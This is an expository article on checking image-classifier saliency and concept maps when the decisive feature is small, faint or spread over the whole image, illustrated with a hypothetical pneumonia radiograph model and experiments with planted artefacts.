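# Checking saliency and concept maps when the feature is too small to see, and feature removal as a substitute

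## Saliency maps, concept maps and what faithfulness means

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs one number for each class. Researchers have developed many methods that try to explain these outputs, and most of them produce a picture. A saliency map is an image-sized grid of scores for how much each pixel contributed to one output of the model. A concept map marks the pixels where a concept is supposedly present and the model uses it. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "striped" or "hospital tag". People usually check either kind of map by looking at it and judging whether the marked pixels make sense, which fails when the feature behind the decision is tiny, faint or spread over the whole image.

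A hospital might buy a model that sorts chest radiographs into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Even if the model did well on films from outside its training data, the radiologists would want to know what it based its predictions on. Many films carry a small printed tag in one corner, and if the intensive care ward printed its own tag, the model could do well by using the tag and ignoring the lungs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cite a real dataset in which the patient's ID correlated heavily with the class the model had to predict. They point out that this leak would be very hard to notice from the raw data and the predictions, but obvious from an explanation that listed the ID among the reasons for a prediction.

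### From a score to a saliency map

For each class, the network computes a raw number called the class score (or logit). The last step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw score because a fall in the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability. Suppose a film scores 3 for pneumonia and 1 for no pneumonia, which gives pneumonia a probability of 88%. If a change to some pixels lowers the second score to −1 and leaves the first at 3, the probability of pneumonia rises to 98%. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability instead, so two maps of the same film can differ just because they explain different outputs. Below, S(x) stands for the pneumonia score of film x.

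Simonyan and colleagues start from an easy case. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, S(x) = w·x + b, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but in the close neighbourhood of one film a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ at that film. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. To get the map, one takes the absolute value of each derivative and puts it at the position of its pixel. (A radiograph is grey, so each pixel has one derivative. For a colour image Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the three.)

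Such a gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel, so it can miss a pixel that contributed a lot to the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient method gives no credit to the only input. A radiograph model could behave the same way if, once the tag reaches a certain brightness, making it slightly brighter no longer changes the score.

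Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any evidence, usually a black one. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the film, accumulates the derivatives on the way, and multiplies the result by the total change in the pixel:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the toy network, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying this by the change in the input, which is 2, gives the input a credit of 1, equal to the full rise in the output from 0 to 1. In general, the credits of all pixels add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, the integral is approximated with 20 to 300 calls to the network.

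With a black baseline, however, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) gives every black pixel a score of zero, regardless of how the model uses it. Air is dark on a radiograph, so if a model recognised a collapsed lung by a black region, that region would be missing from the map. A grey baseline would cause the same problem for pixels of that shade. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) raises this problem for any map that multiplies gradients by pixel values, giving the example of a black ball on a white background that never appears in the map.

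Smilkov and colleagues' own method, SmoothGrad, reduces the speckle that makes raw gradient maps hard to read. They conjecture that the derivatives vary sharply between images that look identical to a person, so the gradient for any single film means little. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the film, computes a gradient map, repeats this about 50 times with fresh noise and averages the maps. They suggest noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. The procedure works with any gradient method, including integrated gradients.

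*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network turns an image into feature maps, small grids that each show where a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the raw pneumonia score with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages these derivatives to get a weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero so that only evidence for the class remains, and stretches the resulting grid over the film. In VGG, a common network of the time, the last convolutional layer produces grids of 14 by 14 cells. If the input image is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so a tag ten pixels wide can fit inside one cell.

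Perturbation methods leave the inside of the network alone. They change the film, run the model again and compare the outputs. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, works like this on an image:

1. A segmentation algorithm cuts the film into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. LIME makes many copies of the film, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each, and runs the model on every copy.
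3. It fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with one input per superpixel (1 for present, 0 for greyed out), and counts copies close to the original film more heavily.
4. The coefficient of each superpixel becomes its value on the map.

Grey is only one possible replacement value for removed pixels. *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a more stable variant of LIME, lists black, a blurred version of the patch and the patch's average as common choices.

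*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides credit among features using the Shapley value from game theory. If players join a team one by one, a player's Shapley value is the average change in the team's payoff when that player joins, taken over all possible orders. For the hospital, the players are pixels or superpixels and the payoff is the model's output. Lundberg and Lee argue for this rule because, among explanations whose credits add up, it alone has three properties. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) puts them in plain words: the explanation reproduces the model's output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature never loses credit when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 players and 10,000! orders, so nobody computes the average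 exactly. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes ways to estimate it, including KernelSHAP, which uses a weighted linear regression much like LIME's.

Two careful definitions of credit can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂), a baseline where both inputs are 0, and an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients follows the straight path from the baseline to the input, along which x₁ is always the smaller number, so x₁ gets all the credit. The Shapley rule switches the inputs from their baseline values one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the second input is switched, and each input is second in half of the orders, so they get ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". If a radiograph model's score followed the weaker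 of two signs, the hospital could likewise have two different maps of one film without either being wrong about the model.

### Concept vectors and TCAV

A saliency map can highlight the corner of a film without showing whether the model responded to lettering, brightness or the edge of the film there. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which the user first names the property to test. The hospital collects films with the tag and a set of random films without it (Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 images for some concepts). It runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and records the activations, which are the numbers that layer outputs. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards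 the tagged films.

The next step resembles a gradient map, with one concept in the place of many pixels. Write f(x) for the activations of film x at that layer and h for the rest of the network, up to the pneumonia score. The directional derivative

∇h(f(x)) · v

measures how fast the pneumonia score rises when the activations move a little way towards "tag". TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, computes this number for every pneumonia film and reports the fraction of films for which it is positive. With a score of 0.9, a nudge towards "tag" would raise the pneumonia score on nine films out of ten.

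Any two sets of images yield a vector, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random images, and accept the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ from 0.5. This guards against noise but not against a confounded set of examples. If every tagged film also came from a portable bedside machine, the vector might well represent that machine's slight blur, and it would do so consistently across all 500 runs. For similar concepts, Kim and colleagues suggest a relative vector, which uses images of the rival concept as the counterexamples. Here that would mean using tagged and untagged films from the same machine, but only if someone had already identified the machine as a possible confounder.

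Because examples define the concept, it need not have a specific location in the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a concept can be encoded globally in the whole image, and the hospital could build a vector for "over-exposed" as easily as one for "tag". But the TCAV score describes a class of films, and it counts only the signs of the derivatives, not their sizes. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) object in *Visual-TCAV* that "grass" and "dimples" could get identical scores for the class "golf ball" even if one of them contributed far more. The derivative can also be positive when the concept is absent, so the pneumonia score may be sensitive to the tag concept even on a film that has no tag.

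### Putting the concept back on the film

Visual-TCAV addresses both gaps, magnitude and location, with separate calculations. It computes the concept vector by subtracting the average activation of the random images from that of the concept images. It then averages over positions, which leaves one number pᵢ for each feature map Fᵢ. The concept map is ReLU(Σ pᵢFᵢ), so a place on the film is bright when the feature maps associated with "tag" are active there. De Santis and colleagues rescale the map against the user's example images so that brightness is comparable between films.

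That formula does not include the class, so the map of "tag" is the same whether the hospital asks about "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A second quantity, the concept attribution, measures how much the tag counts for a class. De Santis and colleagues compute it by applying integrated gradients to the feature maps, with all zeros as the baseline, and keeping only the positive attributions for the class. They weight these by how strongly each feature map is associated with the concept, mask them with the concept map, and sum them into one number. These numbers are not additive across concepts, since "car" and "wheel" share much of the same evidence.

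*CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, finds concepts without needing them named in advance. It gathers images that the model assigns to a class, cuts them into crops, and records the activations of each crop as a row of a matrix A. It then factorises A approximately into U·Wᵀ, where neither U nor W has negative entries. The columns of W are concept vectors, and U holds the amount of each concept in each crop. A person names each concept after looking at the crops where it is strongest. To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts by random factors between 0 and 1, which weakens or removes each concept, then rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. It then calculates each concept's total Sobol index, which is the share of the variation in the output due to that concept, alone or in interaction with others. To locate a concept in a new film, CRAFT treats the amount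 of the concept as a class score and traces it back to the pixels with an ordinary saliency method, such as Grad-CAM. A CRAFT concept map is therefore a saliency map of the concept, and it has the characteristics of the saliency method used to produce it.

Someone who reads a concept map accepts that the model uses the concept and that the concept lies in the marked pixels. Either claim can be false while the other is true. Suppose the network has a reliable detector for lettering, but its last layers give lettering no weight for pneumonia. The map then marks the tag exactly, although the model does not use it. Now suppose the tag does drive the diagnosis, but the map comes from a deep layer where each cell gathers information from a large part of the film. The bright patch may then spread over the shoulder, where there is no tag. A concept such as "over-exposed" has no particular location,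 yet the formula may still highlight one region more than the rest.

Both claims also assume that the vector represents the concept it is named after. Fel and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here, because concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones a model uses. De Santis and colleagues offer the concept map as a qualitative check that the vector has captured the intended concept. That seems reasonable for stripes on a zebra, but the check relies on the user recognizing the concept in the image, which is a problem for a mark that nobody can see on the film.

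### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did on a given input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues come close to a formula for faithfulness with their criterion of local fidelity, which requires an explanation to match the model's behaviour in the vicinity of the input. LIME makes the quantity

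Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

as small as it can while keeping the explanation simple. Here f(z) is the model's output on an altered film z, g(z′) is what the weighted sum predicts for it, and π(z) is larger for films closer to the original. The error that remains is an estimate of unfaithfulness, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing it to the user. It is an honest number about a narrow question, namely how well a weighted sum imitates the model on partly greyed-out copies of one film. A small error on those copies does not guarantee that the same superpixels matter on another film, or that the model treats grey patches as missing evidence.

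A map can be plausible but entirely unfaithful to the model. An edge detector, for example, is a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness. On a chest film it traces the ribs, the outline of the heart and the border of any dense patch in the lung, and a radiologist might well take the result for a sensible reading. But the formula doesn't use the model, so its output would be the same for any classifier. Molnar's chapter *Saliency Maps*, from an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, compares saliency methods that are insensitive to the model and its training data to edge detectors.

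The opposite case is harder to recognise. Suppose the classifier separates the two groups by a noise pattern that one scanner leaves on its films. A faithful map would then be a scatter of dots unrelated to anatomy, and most radiologists would assume the method was faulty. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that pixels that seem scattered at random may be central to the network's decision. Their averaging might remove such dots and leave a more persuasive picture. They had no ground truth, so they judged maps partly by visual coherence, meaning whether the highlights fall on the object rather than the background. By that standard, a map that highlights the tag in the corner does worse than one that highlights the lung, even when the model uses only the tag.

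Sundararajan and colleagues say they found it hard to tell a model's errors from those of the method that explains it. When the map marks the corner, either the classifier or the map may be bad. When it marks the lung, the radiologists will probably be satisfied, but the classifier may still be bad.

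## Three ways a feature can be too small to see

People who check a map by eye rely on an argument that they seldom spell out. It has three premises:

1. If the model relies on a feature, the map marks it.
2. A person who looks at the marked pixels recognises the feature.
3. If the map marks a feature, the model relies on it.

If premises 1 and 2 hold, the radiologists will notice everything the model uses, so if they see nothing odd on the map, the model isn't using anything odd. If premise 3 holds, they can conclude that the model uses whatever the map marks, such as the lung.

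The argument sometimes works. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that wrongly diagnosed pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on one film. Doctors treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, and all four explanation methods highlighted the tube on that film. A radiologist can recognize the tube and guess at once why a model would have learned to associate it with the disease. Cases like this show why people trust the check. Of the 14 studies covered by *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review, five only judged whether the explanations looked plausible.

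This check can miss a feature in three ways. A small-area feature is visible but covers very few pixels, like a tiny marker on a film. A faint feature consists of pixel changes too slight for a person to notice, even if it covers the whole film, as a scanner's noise pattern might. A feature without a location is a property of the whole image, such as sharpness or hue, and it can be obvious. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) makes a similar distinction. People may miss features that networks use because human eyesight isn't acute enough, or because people can't grasp high-frequency patterns that run through the whole image. One feature can have both problems, but they call for different remedies.

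### A visible mark that covers few pixels

ResNet-50, a widely used network, ends in feature maps of 7 by 7 cells when the input is 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell of its Grad-CAM map covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. A spot of 6 by 6 pixels fills 36 of them, or 3.5%. Even if the model relies on this spot and Grad-CAM marks exactly the right cell, which is the best the map can do, the other 988 marked pixels have nothing to do with the decision. If the cell also contains part of a rib and the edge of a dense patch, the radiologist will probably pick one of those as the reason. Premise 2 has then failed, and so has premise 3, because the map marks a rib that the model ignores.

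Premise 1 can fail as well, because Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over each feature map. Take a network whose final layers weigh the 49 cells separately. One feature map detects tags, and only its corner cell affects the pneumonia score, with a derivative of 1. Its weight is then 1/49, or about 0.02. Another feature map detects ribs and has a derivative of 0.1 in every cell, so its weight is 0.1. If each detector responds with strength 1 in one cell, the tag has contributed about ten times as much to the score as the rib, but the rib comes out five times brighter on the map. (ResNet-50 itself avoids this problem, because it averages the cells before its last layer and the derivative is the same in all of them.)

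The best evidence on real lesions comes from Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of test films, and three others drew their own outlines as a human benchmark. The main measure was intersection over union, which is the area two outlines share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven saliency methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM's score was 24% below the human benchmark when averaged over the ten findings, and 76% below it for lung lesions. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. Grad-CAM's expected score rose by 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the smallest and largest examples of a finding.

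Some of this follows from geometry. A coarse map cannot score well on a small target, because even a perfectly chosen cell containing a 6 by 6 spot has an intersection over union of 36/1,024, the same 3.5% as before. But Saporta and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, the hit rate, which counts a map as correct if its brightest pixel lies inside the finding. On this measure too, Grad-CAM was 66% below the radiologists for lung lesions, compared with 29% on average. The classifier detected tubes, pacemakers and other support devices almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (1 would be a perfect ranking), but the map's brightest pixel landed on the device only 36% of the time.

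These numbers measure how well the maps agree with radiologists, not how faithful the maps are to the model. Saporta and colleagues point out that either a bad map or a bad model could produce a low overlap. They suspect that coarse grids are part of the cause, since software stretches a Grad-CAM map of 14 by 14 cells over a film of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell is then about 143 pixels wide, so a lesion 100 pixels wide would fit inside one.

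A more faithful map would not necessarily help. The classifier in *MedicalPatchNet* scores each patch of the film separately and averages the results, so the contribution of every patch is known exactly. But the patches measure 64 by 64 pixels, and the 6 by 6 spot takes up less than 1% of one, so the radiologist still could not tell from the map whether the spot affected the patch's score.

### A change too slight to notice

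A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Take a linear model in which every one of these inputs has a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and let brightness run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. Now shift each input by one step, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each input adds 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004, to the score. Together they add

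150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If there are only two classes and the other class's score stays the same, this would be enough to raise a probability from 5% to 95%. Nobody looking at the screen would notice a change of one brightness step.

The gradient map is the same everywhere, because all the weights have the same size. Integrated gradients with a black baseline does worse. An input of medium brightness, 0.5, gets a credit of 0.005 or −0.005, more than a hundred times the share that belongs to the faint pattern. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to what the image shows, these larger credits mostly cancel out, and their total is typically around 2 in either direction. The pattern therefore moves the score more than the visible picture does, yet the map consists almost entirely of credits for the visible picture. Integrated gradients would give the pattern its full 5.9 if the baseline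 were the same film without the pattern, but choosing that baseline requires already knowing about the pattern.

Real networks are not linear, so they might not use anything like this. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built training sets to test whether they do in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and call it useful if that number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if small, deliberate changes to the image can destroy the correlation. Faint features belong in this group because a change too slight to notice can add or erase them.

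Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary trained classifier. For each training image, they chose a new class and altered the pixels very slightly until the classifier assigned the image to that class. They then gave the image the new label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the resulting training set just looks mislabelled. They trained a new model on it and tested that model on unaltered images with the correct labels. One version of the training set used random new labels, and another moved every class to the next one on the list. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet has larger photographs of animals in nine groups.

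| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, every class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row's training set, the visible content of an image consistently points to the wrong class, so a model that had learned from it would get almost every test image wrong. Guessing would be right 10% or 11% of the time. The alterations were small. The maximum change that Ilyas and colleagues allowed, spread evenly over all inputs, is about two brightness steps out of 255 in both collections.

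The experiment shows that ordinary photographs contain faint features and that a classifier can do reasonably well using only these. It doesn't measure how much they contribute to a model's decision about a particular image, where visible features are also available. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless argue that as long as models rely on such features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They also argue that methods designed to favor readable explanations, such as SmoothGrad, hide features that matter to the model.

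Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute that these features are useful in any deeper sense. They trained networks in four ways, one with labels and three without, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned, relative to a network trained on the raw images. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features kept only 31% of the original performance in the worst of the four cases, against 79% for robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features resemble shortcuts tied to one way of training. They may well be right, but the hospital still has reason to worry, because its classifier learned from labels, which is the setting where the shortcuts work. The radiologists look at the map hoping to catch such shortcuts.

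There is also some evidence that people can partly see such changes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images, which are images altered to fool a network, and chose the label they thought a computer would give each one. They did well above chance on most of the images. So whether a change is too faint to see depends on the image and on the question people are asked. But picking a label from a short list is much easier than noticing, unprompted, a pattern that should not be in a radiograph.

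### A property with no place in the image

If the sickest patients have their films taken by the portable machine, a model could predict pneumonia partly from its slight blur. The blur affects the whole film, so a map that spread the credit evenly would be a uniform grey and wouldn't help the radiologists. In practice the map will not be uniform. Blur changes pixel values most where brightness changes sharply, so a gradient map could well highlight the ribs and the outline of the heart. Software also usually rescales a map so that its highest value appears brightest, which makes some region stand out however small the differences are. The radiologists would see anatomy highlighted and approve the model without learning that it relies partly on blur.

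Unlike the faint pattern, the blur might be obvious to a radiologist looking at the film, but the map cannot mark it. Premise 1 has no clear meaning for a feature that has no pixels of its own, and premise 3 fails because the map marks the ribs.

Researchers have found something similar using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. Broad waves (low frequencies) carry the large areas of light and dark, and narrow waves (high frequencies) carry fine detail. Each wave runs across the entire image, so removing one changes pixels everywhere. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) used this to look for frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that a network uses to recognise one class. They removed each frequency in turn from the images of a class and ranked the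 frequencies by how much the model's error grew. Then they ran the model again on images containing only the top 5% of frequencies.

For most of the ten classes, this filtering sharply reduced the model's accuracy. A small network called ResNet18 recognised 96% of airliners in normal images and 8% in the filtered ones. But it still recognised 80% of the zebras (down from 96%) and 54% of the container ships (down from 94%). When Wang and colleagues filtered images of the other classes to the zebra frequencies, the network called 12% of them zebras, up from 0.2% before filtering. In the same test for container ships, the share rose from 1% to 19%. They take many correct detections together with many false ones as the sign of a shortcut.

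An image stripped of 95% of its frequencies is out of distribution, so some of those false zebras may only show which class the network outputs by default for unfamiliar images. This concern is greatest for one network that Wang and colleagues had trained on images with altered textures, which classified 55% of the filtered images from other classes as Siamese cats. The zebra result has better support because the model also confidently classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra without any filtering.

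The zebra also shows that a frequency shortcut can have a location. The frequencies run through the whole image, but the stripes they form are on the animal. A saliency map of a zebra photograph would probably mark the zebra. The map would be right about the location, but someone checking it would conclude that the model had recognised the animal when it had mostly recognised the stripes. Wang and colleagues found shortcuts that consisted of textures, shapes or colours. They note that shortcuts are easy to identify when they are artificially added and visible, like colour patches or text, but difficult to identify when they occur naturally in the data.

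### Would sharper maps help?

If Grad-CAM's cells are too large to show a feature, an obvious alternative is a method that works pixel by pixel. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called FGVis, which gives every pixel and colour channel its own mask value between 0 (replaced by grey) and 1 (kept). The version the paper uses most searches for the smallest deletion that makes the model stop predicting the original class, and the deleted pixels are the explanation.

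FGVis was tested on photographs of the retina, where diabetes causes several kinds of lesion. The smallest are red dots that cover only a few pixels. When a detection had to overlap the true lesion by at least 50% to count, FGVis found the red dots in 86% of the images that contained them. In an earlier study with a comparable set-up, CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, found them in 50%. CAM did better on haemorrhages, with 97.2% against 90.5% for FGVis, so the gain on red dots does seem to come from resolution rather than from a better method overall.

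Results on chest films are less encouraging. *Deep multiscale convolutional feature learning for weakly supervised localization of chest pathologies* (2018) combines feature maps from the deepest layers with finer ones from earlier layers. It reports notably better results on small findings than two methods that use only the deepest layer, but its localization accuracy was only 0.48 for masses and 0.27 for nodules. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) likewise suggests that one method, XRAI, outlined abnormalities better than its rivals probably because it evaluates small patches one after another.

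A fine map also creates a new problem for premise 3, because a search that can adjust every pixel separately can create a faint feature that wasn't in the image. Wagner and colleagues tested this by asking for an explanation of a class that was plainly absent, such as "limousine" for a photograph of a lizard. Across 1,000 images and four networks, the unguarded search always produced an "explanation" that the network classified as the absent class. Other methods guard against this with coarse or smoothed masks, which bring back the original problem with small features. FGVis instead prevents each neuron from responding more strongly to the explanation than it did to the original image. This rule cut the success rate to 0.2% for one network and zero for the other three.

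For a small-area feature, the reply is largely correct. A map that marks 36 pixels instead of 1,024 lets a radiologist zoom in and see the spot, if the map is faithful at that scale. Higher resolution doesn't help with the faint pattern in the linear model, because integrated gradients already gives each of the 150,528 inputs its own score. It also doesn't help with blur, because a sharper map would only trace the ribs more finely.

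### Maps over frequencies and wavelets

If a model relies on certain frequencies, a more interesting reply is to score each frequency instead of each pixel, as Wang and colleagues did with their ranking. However, the Fourier transform discards location, so a map of frequencies would no longer show that the tag is in the corner. Wavelets, which are short ripples that die out on both sides, are a compromise. A wavelet transform records how strongly ripples of each size and direction occur at each place.

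The method in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) masks parts of an image's wavelet transform, turns the result back into an image and runs the model on it. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, do the same kind of thing with gradients. If z stands for the wavelet coefficients of an image and W⁻¹ for the operation that rebuilds the image from them, their basic map is

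|∂S(W⁻¹(z))/∂z|,

which is the gradient map with coefficients in place of pixels. They also carry over SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. In their example of an elephant, the same trunk and ears matter at several scales at once, through their fine texture, their contours and their coarse outline. On the radiograph, this could help to settle whether the model responds to the lettering on the tag (small ripples) or to its overall brightness (large ones).

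How well this works for a feature without a location depends on the feature. If the model relies on blur, the finest scale should receive a lot of credit all over the film, which a pixel map could not have shown. But the finest scale also contains scanner noise, lung texture and the crisp edge of every rib. The radiologists would learn the size of the pattern but would still have to work out which property it is, for instance by filtering each candidate out of whole images. Hue does not depend on scale, so a map needs separate values for the colour channels. Wagner and colleagues noticed that FGVis preserved the yellow of school buses but not the colours of minivans. They swapped the colour channels to check whether the model relied on colour. The model still recognised 83% of the minivans it had got right before, but only 8% of the school buses.

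The choice of map matters most when a feature is faint, as the linear model shows. Suppose the weights alternate in sign like the squares of a chessboard, in the same way in all three colour channels. This pattern is a single wave with the shortest wavelength the image can hold. A Fourier map puts the entire credit of 5.9 into three coefficients, one per channel, each worth about 2. No pixel map could show the pattern, but an engineer would see three bright points on the Fourier map and know exactly what to look for. A map over the simplest wavelets would spread the same credit over 37,632 coefficients, but all of them belong to the finest scale and the diagonal direction, so adding up the credits by scale and direction would also reveal the pattern.

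If the signs are random, the pattern stays random when written as waves or wavelets, and the average credit per number is still 0.00004. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues extracted look much more like this than like a chessboard, and Li and colleagues describe them as noise-like and meaningless to people. If the pattern were amplified fifty times and put on the radiologists' screen, they could see it, but they could not tell whether it came from the scanner, the disease or the method that drew the map.

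## Testing maps on features planted in the data

Researchers test saliency methods by planting a feature in the training data that the model has to rely on. Because they planted it themselves, they don't have to wonder whether it came from the scanner, the disease or the map. They then draw the map and compare the marked pixels with where they planted the feature. Nobody has to recognise anything on the map, so the feature can be as small or faint as the experimenter likes.

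Testing a map against a planted feature requires knowing what the map should highlight. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from the features that influence the model's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. Faithfulness concerns only the features that influence the prediction. If a hospital added a tag to every pneumonia X-ray but the model still based its diagnosis on the lungs, a map that didn't highlight the tag would be correct. The experimenter therefore has to prove that the model uses the tag before counting its absence from a map as an error.

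### Forcing a model to use a watermark

One earlier test used pictures of dogs and birds against different backgrounds and counted a map as correct if it marked the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a network trained on those pictures was also highly accurate when it saw only the animals. The test could therefore have rejected a faithful map because it marked the dog.

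To fix this, they first change some of the labels at random. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content of the images can then be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time, which is 50% for r = 0.5. They then add the artefact according to the new labels. The hospital would toss a coin for each film, label it "pneumonia" on heads whatever the lungs looked like, and paste the tag onto only those films. A model that scores 95% on new films made the same way must be using the tag. With 200 test films, the chance of reaching 95% by guessing is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

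Zhou and colleagues call the pixels that the artefact changes its effective region. They score a map by the share of its total attribution that falls inside this region F:

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |sᵢ|,

where sᵢ is the map's score for pixel i. If only the region carries information about the label, the share should be close to 100%, whatever the size of the region. A map of random scores would get about the region's share of the area.

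A model can also base its answer on the absence of a mark. Suppose the hospital tags one class of films at the top and the other at the bottom. The model could recognise the second class by the empty space at the top, and a map that highlighted this space would be correct. The region therefore has to include every place where any class could carry a mark. Earlier tests often counted only the mark on the class in question, so they could reject a correct map. The visual check has the same weakness. If only pneumonia films carry a tag, a correct map of a healthy film may highlight an empty corner, and most radiologists would probably blame the method.

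The formula does not work for a feature without a location. If the hospital blurred whole films, the effective region would be the whole film and every map would score 100%. To test blur, experimenters have to confine it to one part of the image, which makes it a different feature from the blur a portable machine produces.

### Bird photographs with five artefacts

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues picked pairs of bird species that a network easily confuses, such as two kinds of tern, and collected 1,200 photographs of each species. They tossed the coin for every label (r = 0.5) and added one of five artefacts to one of the two classes:

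- blur everywhere outside a central circle
- a dimmed centre
- a vertical stripe of shifted colours
- a vertical stripe in which random pixels change colour
- a watermark with the letters "IMG" and four digits, placed at random inside a rectangle

They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. They tested gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP on these networks.

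None of the five methods consistently placed nearly all of its attribution inside the region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% on regions that covered 40% of the image. That is better than the 40% expected from a random map, but almost a third of the attribution still went to pixels unrelated to the label. SHAP's success also depended heavily on the type of artefact.

These averages imply that a pixel inside the region scored about 3.3 times as high as one outside. A viewer might notice that difference when the region fills 40% of the image. If the same ratio held for a spot of 6 by 6 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, the spot would get about 0.24% of the total score, and ordinary speckle could easily hide it. The ratio may not hold at that size, since the experiment didn't include anything so small.

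The maps often marked the watermark's region better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and outputs a default class if it finds none. They add that a method like LIME can easily hide a watermark by greying out a patch, but can hardly create a missing one. They also drew maps at several stages of training. A network has to rely more on the artefact as its accuracy rises, so the attribution inside the region should rise too. This rise was clear for SHAP on watermarks, but weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and artefact.

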